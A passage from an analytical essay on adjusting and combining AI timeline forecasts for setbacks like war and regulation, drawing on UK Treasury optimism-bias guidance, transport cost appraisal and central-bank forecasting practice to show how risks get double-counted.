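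Reporting the middle of the range as a single number means assuming that λ is about 0.5, and nobody has measured λ. The range also shows whether the missing information matters. A company that will build a factory if the chance is above 40% can go ahead in either case, but one with a threshold of 47% should try to find out what the third forecaster meant.

This treatment is right for Lifland's mid-2032 median for the Automated Coder, which he published before AI Futures Project clarified its assumptions. If k for that date were 0.85, his 50% would correspond to an unconditional chance of about 43% to 50%.

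The range assumes that forecasters include between none and all of the correct discount, but someone who worries too much about war could include more than that, which would make λ greater than 1.

### Which forecasts to leave out

An analyst should leave out a forecast if no discount for setbacks can make it relevant to the question. The most common reason is that the forecast is for a different milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts forecast AGI that a panel recognises and customers can buy, while AI Futures Project forecasts a coding system inside one company. Averaging their dates would be meaningless even if both groups had accounted for war in the same way.

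Other forecasts are too unclear to convert, such as the expert panel's disputed 23% for rapid progress or a "most likely year" given without probabilities. To convert a forecast that assumes current trends in AI will continue, a reader would need to know the chance that the research itself disappoints, which is most of what a timeline forecast is supposed to estimate.

An analyst who combines a survey, a newspaper's summary of it and the survey's previous edition counts one group of respondents three times. Including only the latest edition of the survey itself is usually enough.

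A surprising date isn't a good reason to exclude a forecast. If an exclusion is debatable, the analyst can give the pooled result with and without that forecast.

### How public projects handle the same problem

Officials who estimate the cost of roads and hospitals can also count a risk twice. In the UK, they start with a general allowance for optimism, based on how far similar projects overran, and later estimate specific risks, some of which the allowance already covers.

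HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, tells officials to "reduce the optimism bias adjustment in proportion to the level of risk prevented". HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) applies this to an unusual engineering project with an estimated cost of £100 million. The standard adjustment adds 66%, or £66 million. Officials then find a risk that would add £30 million, and spend £10 million to prevent it. They cut the adjustment by £30 million to £36 million, so the total is £146 million. If they had left the adjustment at £66 million, the total would have been £176 million, including £30 million for a risk they had already prevented.

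The rule works less well when officials identify a risk but don't prevent it. Suppose they value the same risk at £30 million on average and decide to live with it. An earlier edition, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2022), subtracted every identified risk from the allowance and then added back those that remained:

66 − 30 + 30 = £66 million.

The 2026 edition subtracts only the risks that officials have prevented, but still adds the ones they haven't. Read literally, it gives

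66 − 0 + 30 = £96 million,

which counts the £30 million twice. The worked case doesn't reveal the difference, because its only risk is fully prevented and both rules give £36 million. For AI forecasts, the older rule is the better model. A forecaster who replaces a vague allowance for "unknown factors" with a specific estimate for war should take the war out of the vague allowance, even though nobody has made war less likely.

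The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) calls a detailed risk assessment and a general percentage allowance "alternative approaches" for reporting a project's total cost. Officials are still expected to do both, because a list of known risks will miss the unforeseen ones. Until July 2021, according to a department change note, officials applied the percentage to a cost that already included the listed risks. They now apply it to the basic cost.

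Transport Scotland's *Risk and Uncertainty* (2014) uses the older method, on the grounds that people are too optimistic about risks as well as basic costs. In one of its examples, the basic cost is £280,000, or £320,000 with risks included. If the allowance were 25%, the newer method would give £350,000 and the older one £400,000.

Either answer can be right, depending on how someone measured the 25%. If past projects ended up 25% above their basic cost, the answer is £350,000, and the older method counts the listed risks twice. If they ended up 25% above a cost that already included risks, the answer is £400,000. Similarly, if researchers found that AI timeline forecasts had been two years too early on average, they would need to know whether those forecasts included setbacks before adding two years to a new one.

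Officials can also make the opposite mistake of cancelling the general allowance because they have risk plans. An LSE blog post on HS2, a British high-speed railway, criticises this because it lets optimism "creep back into the process".

Schedules can hide an allowance. GAO, the US Government Accountability Office, gives the example of a builder who needs two days for paperwork after an inspection. If the scheduler enters those days as a gap between tasks, a manager will see that the inspection is delaying the house but not that the cause is paperwork, which a faster inspection won't shorten. GAO recommends replacing such gaps with named activities that managers can track. Similarly, if an AI forecast includes two years for regulation without labeling them, a reader may add time for regulation again.

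### Where the comparison with AI fails

The UK allowances divide the expected delay among its causes. Nobody has published a similar breakdown for the gap between an AI date that assumes no setbacks and an unconditional one. For an unusual building, such as a specialist hospital, HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* recommends adding up to 39% to the construction time, which can turn 28 months into about 39. It attributes 13% of the overrun to politics and 6% to legislation and regulation. Together these account for about two of the eleven extra months, so an official with a separate estimate of political and legal delay knows roughly how much to remove from the allowance.

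Officials can produce one because they have many finished hospitals and roads to study. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* says adjustments should be based on data from past or similar projects, but nobody has built AGI yet.

Project managers also have more control over delays than AI forecasters do. The guidance on construction time gives each cause of delay a "mitigation factor" from 0 to 1, which measures how far managers have dealt with the cause. In the hospital example, better contractors, site surveys and other measures cut the expected time from 39 months to about 36. The factor looks much like λ, but an AI forecaster who raises λ from 0 to 1 has only become more aware of the risk of war, and the expected date moves later.

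### Deciding whether to pause

A government considering a pause shouldn't use a forecast that already allows for one. Suppose there is a 60% chance of dangerous AI by 2030 without a pause and a 10% chance with one, and forecasters are 80% sure the government will pause. Their unconditional forecast is

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%.

The forecast was low only because the forecasters expected ministers to act. If ministers read it as the danger they face and decide that a pause is unnecessary, the danger rises to 60%.

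The government needs two forecasts, one with a pause and one without. Both should include setbacks outside its control, such as wars, pandemics and pauses by other countries. In the earlier example, war lowers the chance of arrival by 2035 from 60% to 54%, and a possible pause lowers it further to 48%. The forecast without a pause should therefore be 54%. Using 60% would exaggerate the urgency because it leaves out war, while 48% would understate it because it includes the possible pause. The misleading average of 60% and 48% is also 54%, but only because war and the possible pause each lower the chance by six points.

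The question should be worded so that forecasters estimate what would happen if the government decided against a pause, with everything else as it is now, because learning only that no pause occurred would be some evidence of slow progress.

Richard Ngo wants to leave regulation out of his forecasts. This makes sense because a forecast that assumes people will act can't show them what happens if they don't.

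Central banks face a version of this problem. The Bank of England has long published inflation forecasts that assume interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect. If the forecast shows inflation staying above target, the bank may need to raise rates more than markets expect. A forecast that assumed the bank would do whatever was necessary to meet its target would almost always show inflation returning to target, so it wouldn't help the bank choose a rate.

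Even a clearly stated assumption can overlap with other risks. Forecasters often take future oil prices from futures markets, where traders have already allowed for some risk of war. Adding a war's full expected effect on oil prices to those figures would count part of it twice.

The comparison with AI is limited. A central bank sets its own interest rate and can compare its forecasts with actual inflation within a year or two. No single government controls the pace of AI, and a government may get only one chance to decide on a major pause.

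### Planning and investing

Someone who can't influence setbacks but would be hurt by them needs an unconditional forecast. An investor whose data center makes money only if AI reaches a milestone by 2035 loses out whether a war or a technical failure causes the delay. In the running example, the investor should use the unconditional forecast of 48%.

The investor also has to check the discount rate, the annual percentage by which future income counts for less than income today. Many investors raise this rate for risky projects. Suppose an investor normally uses 8% but chooses 10% because a war or new regulation might delay AI. For income nine years away, the increase reduces its present value by about 15%. If the investor has already used the 48%, raising the rate counts most of the delay twice. A higher rate is reasonable if it compensates for the discomfort of uncertain income, because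 a probability covers only the average loss.

Public officials could make the same mistake by combining an unconditional AI forecast with HM Treasury's standard 3.5% discount rate, which would count some disasters twice. One percentage point of that rate covers catastrophes and other unpredictable or economy-wide risks. The 2022 Green Book defines catastrophe risks to include natural disasters and unexpected policy changes, and says they "do not have to be costed separately".

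People preparing safety measures care most about the earliest plausible dates, where the choice of forecast makes less difference. In the earlier example, a 30% risk of a five-year delay pushed back the date by which there was a 10% chance of arrival by only about six months. People who planned around the no-setback date would be ready about six months early, which is usually better than being late.

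| Decision | Most useful forecast |
|---|---|
| Should the government pause AI? | One forecast with the pause and one without, both including outside shocks |
| Should an investor build a data center? | Unconditional |
| When must safety measures be ready? | Early dates from a no-setback forecast |
| Should a company stockpile chips in case of war? | One forecast with the war and one without |

### Which forecast should forecasters publish?

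AI Futures Project chose to forecast the fastest technically feasible progress. This makes sense for a debate about policy, but readers still have to allow for wars and other shocks that the policy wouldn't prevent.

A no-setback date is a worse choice for investors, especially if FutureSearch is right that government action may matter more than anything else. Schwarz and colleagues point out that the US imposed large tariffs on foreign chip suppliers the day before *AI 2027* appeared. They say *AI 2027* left out earlier government intervention "for the sake of the narrative". If governments are likely to slow AI down a lot, k is well below 1, and a no-setback date is a poor guide to what will happen.

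Publishing a no-setback forecast with an estimate of k would serve both groups. AI researchers could supply the forecast, since they know more about algorithms, and specialists in geopolitics could estimate k, since they know more about Taiwan. They would have to agree on the list of setbacks, and the specialists would need to know how soon the researchers expect AI to arrive.

For example, in the AI Futures forecasts from August 2026, Lifland gave a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and Halstead gave 60%. Both concern the same milestone and date and assume the fastest feasible progress, so they can be averaged directly, which gives 55%. If specialists estimated k at 0.9 for that date, multiplying by it would give an unconditional chance of about 50%. Their estimate of k would have to account for everything the forecasts exclude, including AI companies choosing to spend their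 computing power on something other than coding.
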